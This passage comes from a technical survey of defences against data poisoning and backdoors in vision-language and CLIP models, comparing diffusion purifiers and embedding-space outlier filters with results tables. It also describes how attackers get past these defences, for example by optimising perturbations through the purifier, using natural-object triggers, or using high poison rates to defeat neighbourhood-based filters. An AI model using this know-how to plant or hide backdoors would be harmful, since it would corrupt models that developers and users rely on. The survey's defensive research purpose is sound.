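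DiffPure with 100 steps weakened the protection more than JPEG at quality 50 in all 26 comparisons, though usually by only two to five points. The difference is also visible in a plot of the embeddings, where the protected photos still formed a separate group from the clean ones after JPEG compression, but the two groups overlapped more after DiffPure.

Neither DiffPure nor JPEG compression came close to undoing the poisoning. On identity photos with brief prompts, DiffPure raised the malicious user's success rate from 2.14% to 28.15%, compared with 94.00% for unaltered photos. DiffPure thus reversed about 28% of the drop caused by the poisoning, and JPEG compression at quality 50 reversed about 24%.

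Increasing DiffPure from 100 steps to 250 made it less useful to the malicious user in every case, and in 24 of the 26 comparisons it did worse than JPEG at quality 50. Miao and colleagues suggest that the stronger setting also distorts the photos enough to destroy cues to identity. That would fit the trade-off in Nie and colleagues' portraits, but it is a guess. Testing it would require purifying unprotected photos in the same way and measuring how much identification suffers.

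A plain 5×5 Gaussian blur raised $ASR_{id}$ on identity photos to 32.40% with brief prompts and 38.60% with complex ones, and it scored higher than 100-step DiffPure on every kind of photo except those with friends. However, Miao and colleagues noticed that after heavy blurring the model tended to repeat what it had memorised in fine-tuning, regardless of the picture. A model that gives the same name for any face can score well without recognising anyone. Testing the model on photos of strangers would show how much this inflates the scores for blur, and perhaps for the purifiers too.

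The owners in this experiment simulated blur, noise, resizing, cropping and occlusion when searching for the perturbation, but not JPEG compression or diffusion purification. An owner who included those two might lose less protection.

### What this implies for Shadowcast

The 28% may not apply to Shadowcast. Both attacks move embeddings by changing pixels within the same 8/255 limit, which suggests that DiffPure would at least partly reverse a Shadowcast poison. But the malicious user in the privacy experiment needs the photos to become good training examples again, while a defender against Shadowcast only needs them to stop resembling Trump. A purified Biden photo that has lost Biden's exact features would be a poor training example but might be harmless. However, partly purified poisons could still have an effect in sufficient numbers, as with JPEG.

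The nearest measurement comes from multimodal retrieval, in which a VLM looks up images and text in a database to help it answer a question, instead of training on them. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) attacks such a system. In the clean-label version of the attack, the planted images carry small perturbations. ZIP, a purifier that combines a linear transformation with a diffusion model, cut the rate at which the system retrieved planted items by 0.65 and the rate at which it gave the attacker's answer by 0.66. Against planted images with no perturbation, ZIP cut those rates by only 0.267 and 0.04, so most of the benefit seems to come from removing perturbations.

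Purification lowered the system's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.70 even when there was no attack. Cleaning the 335,135 images in the database also took about 23 hours on four A100 graphics processors, or roughly one second of processor time per image.

Jian and Yang tried geometric augmentation and JPEG compression on their poisoned preference pairs. Each defense reduced the attack's success in some settings, but the attack remained effective in others. It is unknown whether a diffusion purifier would work better on this kind of data.

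### Two results on other kinds of model

Diffusion is slow, which is one reason to look for alternatives. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that DiffPure takes about 2.3 seconds per image, and that its own method takes about 1.1 seconds because it stops adding noise early. At 2.3 seconds per image on one processor, purifying 3,500 images takes a little over two hours, which is tolerable, but purifying the images in the 595,000 pairs that LLaVA's developers used to train its connector would take about 16 days.

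*PureVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi et al., 2025) replaces the long denoising process with a single pass through a network. An encoder turns the image into an 8×8 grid of vectors. The network swaps each vector for the closest of 512 entries in a learned codebook, and a decoder redraws the image from those entries. A small perturbation usually cannot change which entry is closest, so it rarely reaches the decoder. A second network, trained to tell real pictures from redrawn ones, keeps the output sharp.

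The tests used CIFAR-10 image classifiers, not VLMs, and three clean-label attacks that each poisoned 1% of the training data. The table gives poison success, with accuracy on clean pictures in brackets.

| Defence | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.00% (94.84%) | 43.95% (94.89%) | 46.00% (89.84%) |
| JPEG | 0.00% (90.00%) | 1.78% (92.94%) | 0.00% (90.40%) |
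| Diffusion purifier | 0.00% (90.93%) | 1.64% (90.99%) | 0.00% (91.53%) |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0.00% (92.80%) | 1.64% (94.61%) | 0.00% (91.43%) |

Bullseye Polytope is the most relevant attack here because it places poisons around a target in feature space, much as Shadowcast does. PureVQ-GAN and JPEG both stopped it completely. Shadowcast survived JPEG on three of four tasks, so these classifier poisons are evidently much easier to remove, and the table mostly shows that PureVQ-GAN preserves accuracy slightly better. Branch and colleagues say PureVQ-GAN is more than 50 times as fast as diffusion. They give no timings, but the figure is plausible because PureVQ-GAN needs one pass and diffusion needs hundreds. They also did not test an attacker who knew about the codebook and could search for perturbations that push vectors across the boundary to a different entry.

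The other result concerns textual inversion, which teaches an image generator a new object from a handful of pictures by training the embedding of one new word. Artists can poison their pictures to make this fail, so here too the purifier helps the person they want to stop. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu et al., 2025) compares several ways around such poisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The score is the similarity between the generated images and clean pictures of the object, and the poisoned column averages six attacks.

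| Defence | Clean pictures | Poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Regen (diffusion) | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| PDMPure (diffusion) | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| JPEG and high-noise training | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Safe-Zone Training | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Both diffusion purifiers failed. Regen left clean pictures intact but did not remove the poison from altered ones. PDMPure scored about the same on clean and poisoned pictures, but only because it destroyed so much of the object in both.

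JPEG beat both, the reverse of what Miao and colleagues found with 100-step DiffPure. One likely reason is that these attackers had aimed their poisons at diffusion models. Regen ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same generator the defender was trying to train, so the perturbation may have disrupted the purifier too. A defender should probably avoid a purifier that uses the same network as the model under attack.

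Safe-Zone Training, the full method of Styborski and colleagues, adds two changes to JPEG compression. It trains only on heavily noised copies of each picture, and it counts errors only in the region around the object. The first change works for the same reason as DiffPure, because the poisons act mainly at low and middle noise levels and heavy noise hides them, but the trainer never has to reconstruct a clean picture. Together the changes raised the score on poisoned pictures to 0.46, equal to ordinary training on clean ones. These changes don't transfer directly to VLMs, whose fine-tuning loss is computed on words and has no noise levels to choose from.

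### Attacks through the purifier

Researchers have tested diffusion purifiers against adaptive attacks many times, but on altered test images rather than fine-tuning data. Nie and colleagues attacked their own purifier, DiffPure, by computing gradients through the whole denoising process, and reported that a CIFAR-10 classifier behind it still labelled 70.64% of attacked images correctly. That figure fell to 39.86% when they made the denoising deterministic, so much of the robustness depended on randomness.

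*DiffAttack* (2023) then reduced the 70.64% robust accuracy to 46.88%. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found mistakes in how earlier attacks had computed their gradients, and objected to judging an attack by a single random purification. When they corrected the gradients and counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications fooled the classifier, robust accuracy dropped below 17.19%. They argue that the gradients not only find gaps in the defence but also steer the denoiser, itself a neural network, into producing the attacker's image, so its output no longer has to look like an ordinary photograph.

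The 17.19% figure is probably too pessimistic for poisoned training data. Purification is random, so an attacker who can resubmit the same image to a spam filter needs only one attempt to succeed. When a defender purifies a dataset, each image is processed once and the poisoner cannot retry, so the relevant measure is the average share of poisons that survive.

Kassis and colleagues also built an attack from low-frequency perturbations, which change neighbouring pixels together. This attack is more worrying for a defender of training data. It reduced robust accuracy to about 0% even when the classifier took a majority vote over many purified copies, so its success did not depend on a lucky draw of the purification noise. We would expect this from averaging, since noise hides a change in one pixel far better than a change across a region.

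Newer purifiers resist the low-frequency attack better. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 and confirmed 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure. They also tested a purifier that adjusts the image over many rounds, comparing the denoiser's output at several noise levels. It kept 90.10% accuracy when combined with a learned model of what perturbations look like. They ran this on only 64 images at a time because the attack requires so much computation, and the purifier is also slow. Nobody seems to have tried it on full-size photographs for a VLM.

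Lin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for VLMs. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a web shop with five products and altered the photo of one wrong product so that the model would choose it. The changes were as large as 64/255, which a person can see. The table gives the share of 60 pages on which the model still chose correctly. The last row uses the same four-step purifier as the third row, but with more noise.

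| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker optimises through it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level 0.2 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Diffusion, four steps | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion, four steps, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Diffusion did much better than JPEG in both columns, and adding more noise helped most against the informed attacker. The noisier version reduced accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the standard version. A stronger attack could lower the figures in the right-hand column further. Lin and colleagues also found that a median of 91% of a low-frequency perturbation's energy remained in the product photo after four-step purification. The purifier had mostly disabled the attack without removing the perturbation, which leaves much for an informed attacker to exploit.

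A poisoner could use the same approach by including the purifier in the search for the perturbation, as Shadowcast did with cropping and JPEG. No published work seems to have done this for VLM fine-tuning data. The poisoner would have to run the denoiser and compute gradients through it at every step of the search, perhaps 2,000 times per image, but only for a few dozen images, whereas the defender has to purify the entire dataset. Four-step purifiers make purifying a whole dataset practical, but they also reduce the computation the poisoner needs for gradients.

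## Diffusion cleaning of images that carry backdoor triggers

A black square or a blended trigger is larger and more structured than a Shadowcast perturbation. Neither trigger looks much like random noise, so a diffusion model may reconstruct it along with the rest of the scene.

*Mask and Restore* (2023) tried DiffPure on 500 test images for backdoored classifiers and reports that it removed triggers only partially, leaving a high attack success rate. DiffPure also changed fine details that a face recognition model needed.

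SampDetox and ZIP are diffusion purifiers built specifically for triggers. Both work well on small-image classifiers, but on VLMs they have usually left the backdoor working, often while considerably reducing clean performance.

A defender can use either one to clean the training images, or to clean each test image so that the trigger is hidden from a model that has already learned it. Most of the experiments clean test images, so their results may look like stronger evidence about protecting a fine-tuning set than they are.

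### SampDetox: weak noise everywhere, strong noise in places

In *SampDetox*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024) first measured how much noise different triggers can withstand. They added triggers from ten attacks to 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 images, then mixed in random noise until the backdoored classifier stopped giving the attacker's answer. A trigger that slightly warps the image failed when noise made up about 7% of the mixture, while stripes across the whole image lasted until about 43%. Triggers that withstood a lot of noise were generally easy to see.

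SampDetox uses this pattern in two stages:

1. It adds 20 steps of noise to the whole image, out of the diffusion model's 1,000, and denoises the result. This is meant to destroy faint triggers.
2. It compares the result with the original image around each pixel. A conspicuous trigger should come back less accurately than ordinary content, because the diffusion model has not learned to draw it. Where the two versions differ more, SampDetox adds more noise, up to 120 steps, and denoises again.

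On the schedule that Yang and colleagues used, 20 steps correspond to noise with a standard deviation of roughly 5 colour levels, and 120 steps to about 25, so the first stage adds very little noise. Against the stripes, that stage alone left an ASR of 92.33%, and adding the second stage reduced it to 11.03%. But the classifier then labelled only 65.06% of the striped images correctly, so removing the trigger did not always restore the image.

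### ZIP: blur the image, then redraw it

*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (2023) introduced ZIP, the purifier that *Poisoned-MRAG* used on a retrieval database. ZIP first applies a linear transformation, such as blurring, to destroy the trigger. A pretrained diffusion model then generates a sharp image, taking the broad layout and colours from the blurred copy and filling in the detail.

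ZIP does not need to find the trigger, see clean examples, or access the attacked model. Its weakness is that anything coarse enough to survive the blur also guides the reconstruction. Blurring can remove a patch three pixels wide, but it turns a much wider black square into a dark smudge, which the diffusion model may sharpen back into a square.

### Results on small images

Yang and colleagues tested both purifiers on classifiers by cleaning the test images. The table gives ASR, with accuracy on clean images in brackets. The patch is a 3×3-pixel checkerboard, and the blended trigger is a faint Hello Kitty picture. Tiny-ImageNet images are 64×64 pixels.

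| Images and trigger | No defence | SampDetox | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 99.97% (92.00%) | 2.11% (89.57%) | 7.17% (88.12%) |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 99.51% (93.85%) | 1.96% (90.23%) | 8.72% (88.51%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, patch | 99.96% (56.61%) | 4.40% (53.95%) | 7.34% (52.28%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, blended | 99.47% (56.36%) | 5.31% (53.20%) | 9.52% (51.48%) |

SampDetox's developers report that all ten attacks tested on CIFAR-10 had a lower attack success rate (ASR) against SampDetox than against ZIP. ZIP's developers likewise report that ZIP beat earlier defences on several datasets.

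### SampDetox against blended triggers on VLMs

Liu and colleagues ran SampDetox as a baseline for their filter, *TCAP*. They fine-tuned three VLMs with LoRA on five datasets. In each dataset, 10% of the examples were poisoned with a blended trigger to teach the model to answer "Backdoor Attack!". They describe SampDetox's noise as pre-processing, so they may have cleaned either the training images or the test images.

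The table gives ASR without and with SampDetox, and clean performance in brackets. Clean performance is accuracy, except that DocVQA uses a text-similarity score and Recap-COCO uses CIDEr.

| Dataset | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science quiz) | 93.60 → 85.47 (96.88 → 75.31) | 96.03 → 76.45 (89.19 → 76.90) | 86.17 → 67.13 (96.58 → 89.44) |
| PhD (yes/no questions about image content) | 85.33 → 74.87 (89.00 → 82.97) | 94.77 → 84.40 (87.77 → 76.63) | 87.67 → 71.73 (89.80 → 81.70) |
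| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 91.16 → 73.01 (57.17 → 43.35) | 100.00 → 83.35 (31.66 → 28.32) | 98.93 → 90.31 (89.07 → 79.13) |
| Recap-COCO (photo captions) | 90.17 → 79.16 (65.35 → 60.25) | 92.83 → 77.11 (64.02 → 54.39) | 93.50 → 75.36 (62.55 → 63.47) |
| SEED-Bench (general questions) | 94.10 → 84.20 (77.83 → 63.87) | 96.27 → 82.03 (72.13 → 70.67) | 97.37 → 85.07 (80.37 → 75.67) |

SampDetox lowered ASR by 8 to 20 points, but ASR never fell below 67%. Clean performance fell in 14 of the 15 cases. The worst trade-off was for InternVL2.5 on ScienceQA, where accuracy fell by 21.6 points and ASR by only 8.1.

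The damage depends partly on the type of image. InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL lost far more on scanned documents than on photo captions. LLaVA-NeXT lost little on documents, but it could barely read them to begin with.

Some of this may happen because the diffusion model was trained on a different kind of image. Yang and colleagues cleaned test images for a classifier that recognised 100 celebrities with 94.38% accuracy. Accuracy on clean images fell to 92.06% with a diffusion model trained on faces and to 55.47% with one trained on ImageNet, a broad collection of pictures. Both models removed a patch trigger almost completely. A purifier trained mostly on ordinary photographs could damage a map or an invoice in the same way.

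### ZIP against a black square

Rong and colleagues compared their own filter with ZIP, which they applied to test images. Their trigger was a black square with sides 1/16 as long as the image's shorter side. The table has the same format as the last one, with CIDEr for Flickr30k and accuracy for the other datasets.

| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science quiz) | 97.32 → 66.48 (91.72 → 79.97) | 97.12 → 73.47 (91.47 → 70.50) |
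| IconQA (abstract diagrams) | 87.85 → 67.97 (80.51 → 77.60) | 92.13 → 75.77 (89.96 → 86.89) |
| Flickr30k (photo captions) | 82.80 → 6.60 (71.03 → 36.88) | 76.60 → 34.00 (48.55 → 29.62) |
| RSVQA (satellite images) | 99.90 → 5.78 (72.01 → 62.57) | 99.76 → 10.31 (65.21 → 54.44) |

ZIP nearly stopped the attack on satellite images but was much less effective on the science quiz and the diagrams. The kind of picture probably matters here, because a diffusion model is more likely to paint over a black square in a satellite photograph, where it is out of place, than in a diagram, where solid shapes with sharp edges are normal. Relative trigger size can't explain the difference, because the square took up the same fraction of the image's shorter side in every case.

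How much the defence lowers performance depends on how much detail the task needs. Accuracy fell by only about three points on IconQA, which asks questions such as how many balls are in a drawing. ScienceQA includes maps, where a blurred label or border can change the answer. On Flickr30k, LLaVA lost almost half of its caption score, so some of ZIP's success there may come from destroying the picture along with the trigger.

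*BadToken* (2025), which presents an attack that swaps individual words in a caption, also tested ZIP on a backdoored LLaVA's test images. ZIP weakened the attack but did not eliminate it. Patches were a particular problem because enough of the patch remained after purification to activate the backdoor.

### The same attacks on both purifiers

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared SampDetox and ZIP in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*. They trained only LLaVA-1.5's connector, on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and cleaned the test images. The table gives ASR after SampDetox / ZIP for three of their six attacks. Without a defence, ASR was at least 98% in every case shown.

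| Dataset | Patch | Blended | Slight warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (questions) | 94.53 / 80.47 | 98.83 / 84.77 | 95.31 / 7.03 |
| OKVQA (questions) | 91.80 / 85.16 | 100.00 / 99.22 | 95.70 / 3.91 |
| COCO (captions) | 40.62 / 34.25 | 90.23 / 65.23 | 87.50 / 5.86 |
| Flickr8k (captions) | 62.11 / 58.11 | 94.92 / 91.41 | 78.52 / 1.95 |

ZIP had the lower attack success rate in all 24 combinations of attack and dataset, the reverse of the ranking on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a third method, so they had a reason to want both purifiers to do badly, but no reason to favor one over the other.

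ZIP also performed quite differently here than in Rong and colleagues' experiment. On Flickr8k with a patch trigger, it lowered the caption score by about 9%, from 133.23 to 120.75, and left an ASR of 58.11%. On Flickr30k, Rong and colleagues saw the score fall by almost half and the ASR end at 6.60%. They may have used a harsher transformation. The much higher poison rate in the newer experiment, 50% against 10%, could also have made the backdoor harder to remove.

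ZIP's effectiveness also depends on the VLM. On VQAv2 with a patch trigger, the ASR after ZIP was 28.26% on InstructBLIP and 98.05% on a Qwen model. However, ZIP also lowered InstructBLIP's clean score from 66.20 to 52.41.

### Why the small-image results do not carry over

Part of the answer is probably resolution. Yang and colleagues derive the KL divergence between the noised versions of a clean image $x_c$ and the same image with a trigger, $x_p$:

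$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{2(1-\alpha_t)}\,\|x_c - x_p\|^2.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the fading factor from DiffPure's noising step. The squared distance is summed over all pixels, so if the trigger changes each pixel by the same amount, the squared distance is 64 times as large for a 256×256 image as for a 32×32 one. Hiding the trigger equally well then takes noise about eight times as strong relative to the picture, so twenty steps may be enough for CIFAR-10 but far too few for a larger photograph.

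*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) also tested both purifiers as baselines for its own method, using them to clean test images for classifiers at the two sizes. Against a blended pattern of random noise, SampDetox left an ASR of 0.72% on CIFAR-10 and 97.71% on Imagenette, a set of photographs used at 256×256. ZIP left 4.58% on Imagenette. In the paper's example, some of the noise pattern is still visible after SampDetox.

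Resolution is only part of the explanation. When Yu and colleagues instead blended in a faint cartoon elephant as the trigger, SampDetox left an ASR of only 1.19% on Imagenette, compared with 15.77% for ZIP. SampDetox also reduced the ASR of a backdoored CLIP model to 0.33% on one dataset and 4.08% on another. That attack used an invisible perturbation as its trigger, which weak noise removes more easily than a visible one.

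Zhang and colleagues found that changing an image's pixels barely reduced the attack success rate of a backdoored LLaVA, although the same changes worked on a backdoored CLIP. Spreading LLaVA's attention evenly over the image stopped the backdoor, even with the trigger's pixels intact. They conclude that VLM backdoors work differently, depending on abnormal attention rather than low-level visual patterns.

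Their table suggests that this claim is too strong. ZIP cut the warping attack's success rate to between 2% and 7% on the same VLM, with only small losses on clean images in most cases, so changing pixels can work if it destroys the trigger. A more modest reading is that a VLM can recognise a trigger from its remnants. This fits *BackdoorVLM*'s proposal that part of a blended pattern is enough to set off the backdoor.

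### Cleaning the training set instead

Yang and colleagues tested SampDetox on the training images of CIFAR-10 classifiers, leaving the test images unchanged. The ASR of the blended attack fell from 99.96% to 1.45%. The ASR of the stripe attack fell to 1.78%, compared with 11.03% when they cleaned test images. A trigger that is damaged differently in each training image may be too inconsistent to learn, even if traces remain.

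Cleaning an image does not correct its label. With the blended attack, the poisoned images kept the attacker's labels after cleaning, and accuracy on clean images fell from 93.41% to 87.67%. Yang and colleagues raised it to 91.59% by relabelling images with the first cleaned model's predictions and training again. Similarly, cleaning a VLM dataset can leave an ordinary photograph paired with the answer "Backdoor Attack!". A developer could remove such answers with a text search if the attacker always used the same phrase, but not if each false answer were plausible.

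The processing time is manageable for a small dataset. Yu and colleagues measured 12.2 seconds per 256×256 image for SampDetox on an A100 graphics processor and 1.04 seconds for ZIP. At those rates, 10,000 images would take about 34 hours with SampDetox and 3 hours with ZIP. Yang and colleagues found that SampDetox gave nearly the same results on CIFAR-10 with a faster denoising method.

### Triggers that a diffusion model would draw

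To test SampDetox against informed attackers, Yang and colleagues added noise to the poisoned images during training so that the trigger would withstand noise. This did not help the attacker. At the highest noise level, a patch trigger still had an ASR of 82.12% without a defence, but 2.33% with SampDetox. The warping trigger stopped working altogether, with or without the defence. Unlike the strongest attacks on DiffPure, these attacks did not use gradients computed through the purifier.

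SampDetox finds conspicuous triggers by looking for content that the diffusion model redraws badly, so a natural object makes a good trigger. Yang and colleagues tested an attack whose trigger combines two natural images, and SampDetox only lowered its ASR from 90.17% to 37.28%. They acknowledge that the method can fail against physical objects for the same reason. A good purifier would preserve a trigger such as a particular hat or coffee mug.

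## Outlier filters in embedding space, from CLIP pre-training to preference data

A filter only has to detect that an example is suspicious, whereas a purifier has to destroy the trigger without ruining the rest of the image. The filter then discards the image together with any false answer attached to it. One family of filters flags images whose encoder embeddings lie in unusually sparse regions of embedding space.

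Outlier filters found nearly all the backdoor images in data for training a CLIP model from scratch. When Jian and Yang applied the same three outlier scores to their poisoned preference pairs, two of them did far worse than picking examples at random.

### Three scores for an empty neighbourhood

The simplest score, k-distance, is the distance $k\text{-dist}(q)$ from an image's embedding $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. With $k=16$, it is the radius of the smallest ball centred on $q$ that contains 16 other points.

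Some ordinary images are naturally far apart, however, and k-distance flags all of them. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing the radius at $q$ with the radius at each of its $k$ nearest neighbours $o$:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \text{NN}_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}.$$

A score of 1 means that the region around $q$ is about as dense as the regions around its neighbours. A score of 2 means that its ball must be about twice as wide as theirs to contain as many points.

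Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, point out that a ratio of radii is not a ratio of densities. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the area, but in ten dimensions it multiplies the volume by 1,024. An embedding may have a thousand coordinates, yet the images in one region may differ from each other in only a few independent ways, so the effective dimension varies from place to place. It is possible to estimate this local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from how fast neighbours accumulate. If doubling the radius takes in eight times as many points, the dimension is 3. The dimensionality-aware outlier score (DAO) uses the estimate at each neighbour as an exponent:

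$$\text{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \text{NN}_k(q)} \left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\text{LID}_o}.$$

SLOF is the special case in which every dimension is 1.

The scores can disagree completely. Suppose three images have the values below, and that all the neighbours of a given image are alike.

| Image | Own radius (k-distance) | Neighbours' radius | Neighbours' LID | SLOF | DAO |
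|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.5** | 0.5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | **2.0** | 4.0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.5 | **57.7** |

Image A has the largest radius, but everything around it is just as spread out, so SLOF and DAO score it as normal. SLOF ranks B first, while DAO ranks C first because, in ten dimensions, a ball 1.5 times as wide has about 58 times the volume, so C's surroundings are about 58 times as sparse as its neighbours'.

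In tests on artificial data with two clusters, Anderberg and colleagues found that DAO and the competing methods did equally well when both clusters had the same dimension, and that DAO outperformed them as the dimensions diverged. They also note that a ratio well below 1 is abnormal, since it indicates an unusual concentration of points. DAO is not designed to detect such concentrations, and a filter that removes the highest-scoring points will keep the points in them.

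### Why triggered images stand out in CLIP's training data

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, trained CLIP models on the 2.3 million captioned web images in CC3M whose links still worked. In their main attack, they put a small black-and-white patch on 0.01% of the images, about 230, and gave those images captions about bananas. The trained model then classified 100% of test images with the patch as bananas.

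CLIP's training pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from other captions. The triggered images share a strong visual feature and similar captions, so they cluster away from ordinary pictures. The filter compares each image with a random sample of about 2,000 images. If it compared all 2.3 million at once, the triggered images would be close neighbours of each other. At a poison rate of 0.01%, roughly four in five samples contain no other poison, so a triggered image's nearest neighbours are distant clean images. A clean photograph of a dog, by contrast, usually has similar photographs nearby.

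The encoder that computes these embeddings has already trained on the poisoned data, and the trigger stands out because the model has learned it. The defender therefore trains a backdoored model, uses it to find the poisons, and trains again. Scoring the whole dataset takes about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, but each training run takes about 100 GPU-hours.

Huang and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a random poisoned image gets a higher outlier score than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing. With a ResNet-50 encoder, k-distance reached 99.75% on the patch attack, and SLOF and DAO both reached 99.86%. A clean-label version, which put the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas, was slightly harder to detect, and all three methods scored about 97%.

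Detection was less reliable with ViT-B/16, a transformer encoder. AUC was between 95% and 98% for the patch but only about 70% for the clean-label version. The more elaborate scores were not consistently better. On a blended trigger, k-distance reached 99.68%, compared with 88.43% for SLOF and 84.50% for DAO. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering with ResNet-50, then training whatever encoder the developer wants on the remaining data.

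When poisons are this rare, a detector with an excellent AUC can still have very low precision. To catch 95% of the patch poisons, SLOF had to flag 0.25% of the clean images. It flagged about 5,700 clean images for 220 poisons, a precision of about 4%.

### Retraining on the filtered data

A developer with millions of web images can discard some of them with little harm. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of examples with the highest DAO scores and trained a new model from scratch. The patch's attack success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes dropped from 17.0% to 16.2%.

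The loss is small partly because many clean outliers were junk. Some were "image no longer available" placeholders still paired with the missing photograph's caption. The filter also found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. These pictures gave the dataset a backdoor that nobody had planted. When Huang and colleagues reconstructed a cake-like pattern from their model and pasted it onto test photographs, the model matched 92.38% of them to the cake caption.

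They compared filtering with two defences by Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman that keep all the data and change the training. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduced the first, RoCLIP, which keeps a changing pool of random captions. Every few passes through the data, RoCLIP pairs each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A picture of a deer with a false caption about a truck will probably get a caption about a deer, or at least not one about a truck. The attack works only if the model trains on the false pair consistently, so these interruptions weaken it. But clean images also lose their exact captions, which lowers accuracy.

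SafeCLIP (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023, *Better Safe than Sorry*) first trains on images and captions separately, so that similar images cluster together and so do similar captions. After one pass of joint training at a low learning rate, it measures how well each image matches its caption. Pairs that match well form a safe set, which receives normal CLIP training. Images and captions in the remaining pairs are still trained on separately, and the safe set grows by 1% after each pass. In a test on a million pairs, the first safe set held 11.4% of the data and had a poison rate of 0.000375%, compared with 0.05% in the full dataset.

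The table shows ASR after each defence, with ImageNet accuracy in brackets. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both add training objectives that are known to improve CLIP, so for a fair comparison, Huang and colleagues also retrained on the filtered data with such an objective (last column).

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | DAO filter | DAO filter, extra objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% (17.0%) | 0.1% (12.8%) | 0.0% (17.2%) | 0.0% (16.2%) | 0.0% (17.4%) |
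| Patch, clean-label | 95.0% (17.1%) | 0.0% (12.7%) | 19.9% (17.0%) | 0.0% (16.7%) | 0.0% (17.5%) |
| Photo-filter effect | 78.7% (16.7%) | 14.6% (12.5%) | 54.5% (16.7%) | 9.6% (16.1%) | 0.3% (17.4%) |
| Slight warping | 83.8% (16.2%) | 13.4% (12.6%) | 9.4% (17.4%) | 0.5% (16.7%) | 0.1% (17.6%) |
| Blended | 75.9% (16.8%) | 51.4% (12.2%) | 53.6% (17.6%) | 0.6% (15.8%) | 0.0% (17.5%) |
| One mislabelled image | 100.0% (16.8%) | 100.0% (15.2%) | 100.0% (17.2%) | 0.0% (16.3%) | 0.0% (17.7%) |

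SafeCLIP's weaker result on the clean-label patch makes sense, because those captions match their images. The last row is harder to explain. That attack pairs a single photograph with many false captions to make the model misclassify only that photograph. RoCLIP's paper reports that it cut the success of such attacks from 93.75% to 12.5%, and SafeCLIP's reports a fall to 0%. Part of the disagreement may come from sample size. Yang and colleagues attacked 16 photographs in the SafeCLIP paper, whereas Huang and colleagues describe choosing one, which allows only a rate of 0% or 100%. Sample size does not explain the disagreement over the blended trigger, where SafeCLIP's developers measured an ASR of 0.3% against a higher poison rate. Huang and colleagues ran rival methods with the recommended settings on a different copy of the data, so the middle columns are less certain than the rest.

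### How the poison rate changes the scores

Web-scale datasets are so large that an attacker can usually alter only a tiny fraction of them. A fine-tuning set may hold a few thousand images, so an attacker can more easily poison 5% or 10% of it. Huang and colleagues tested higher poison rates with the patch trigger, but still during CLIP training. They also tested LID, the exponent in DAO, as a score on its own. The figures are AUC, with $k=16$ except in the last row.

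| Poison rate | k-distance | SLOF | DAO | LID alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.75% | 99.86% | 99.86% | 99.29% |
| 1% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.29% |
| 5% | 100.00% | 99.87% | 99.66% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 95.39% | 63.00% | 64.88% | 1.18% |
| 10%, $k=256$ | 100.00% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 0.00% |

At a 10% poisoning rate, a sample of 2,048 images contains about 205 poisons, so all 16 nearest neighbours of a poison can be other poisons. SLOF then gives that poison a normal score. Raising $k$ to 256 makes the score work again, because there are too few poisons to fill the neighbourhood. A defender who expects many poisons should therefore use a large $k$.

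LID's AUC was near zero, which means that almost every poisoned image scored below almost every clean one. The score still separated the two groups nearly perfectly, but in the opposite direction, so a defender who removed the highest-scoring images would have kept almost all the poisons. The trigger itself was the same as before, but a different number of images carried it.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter. This attacker controlled the training and added the poisons' SLOF scores to the loss, so that the model would learn to place them in ordinary-looking neighbourhoods. Detection improved slightly, to an AUC of 100% for SLOF. They argue that the attacker cannot prepare for every random sample the defender might draw. But a data poisoner normally has no control over training and full control over the poisoned images, and might do better by optimising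 those images with a separate CLIP model as a stand-in.

### Correct preference pairs that teach a wrong answer

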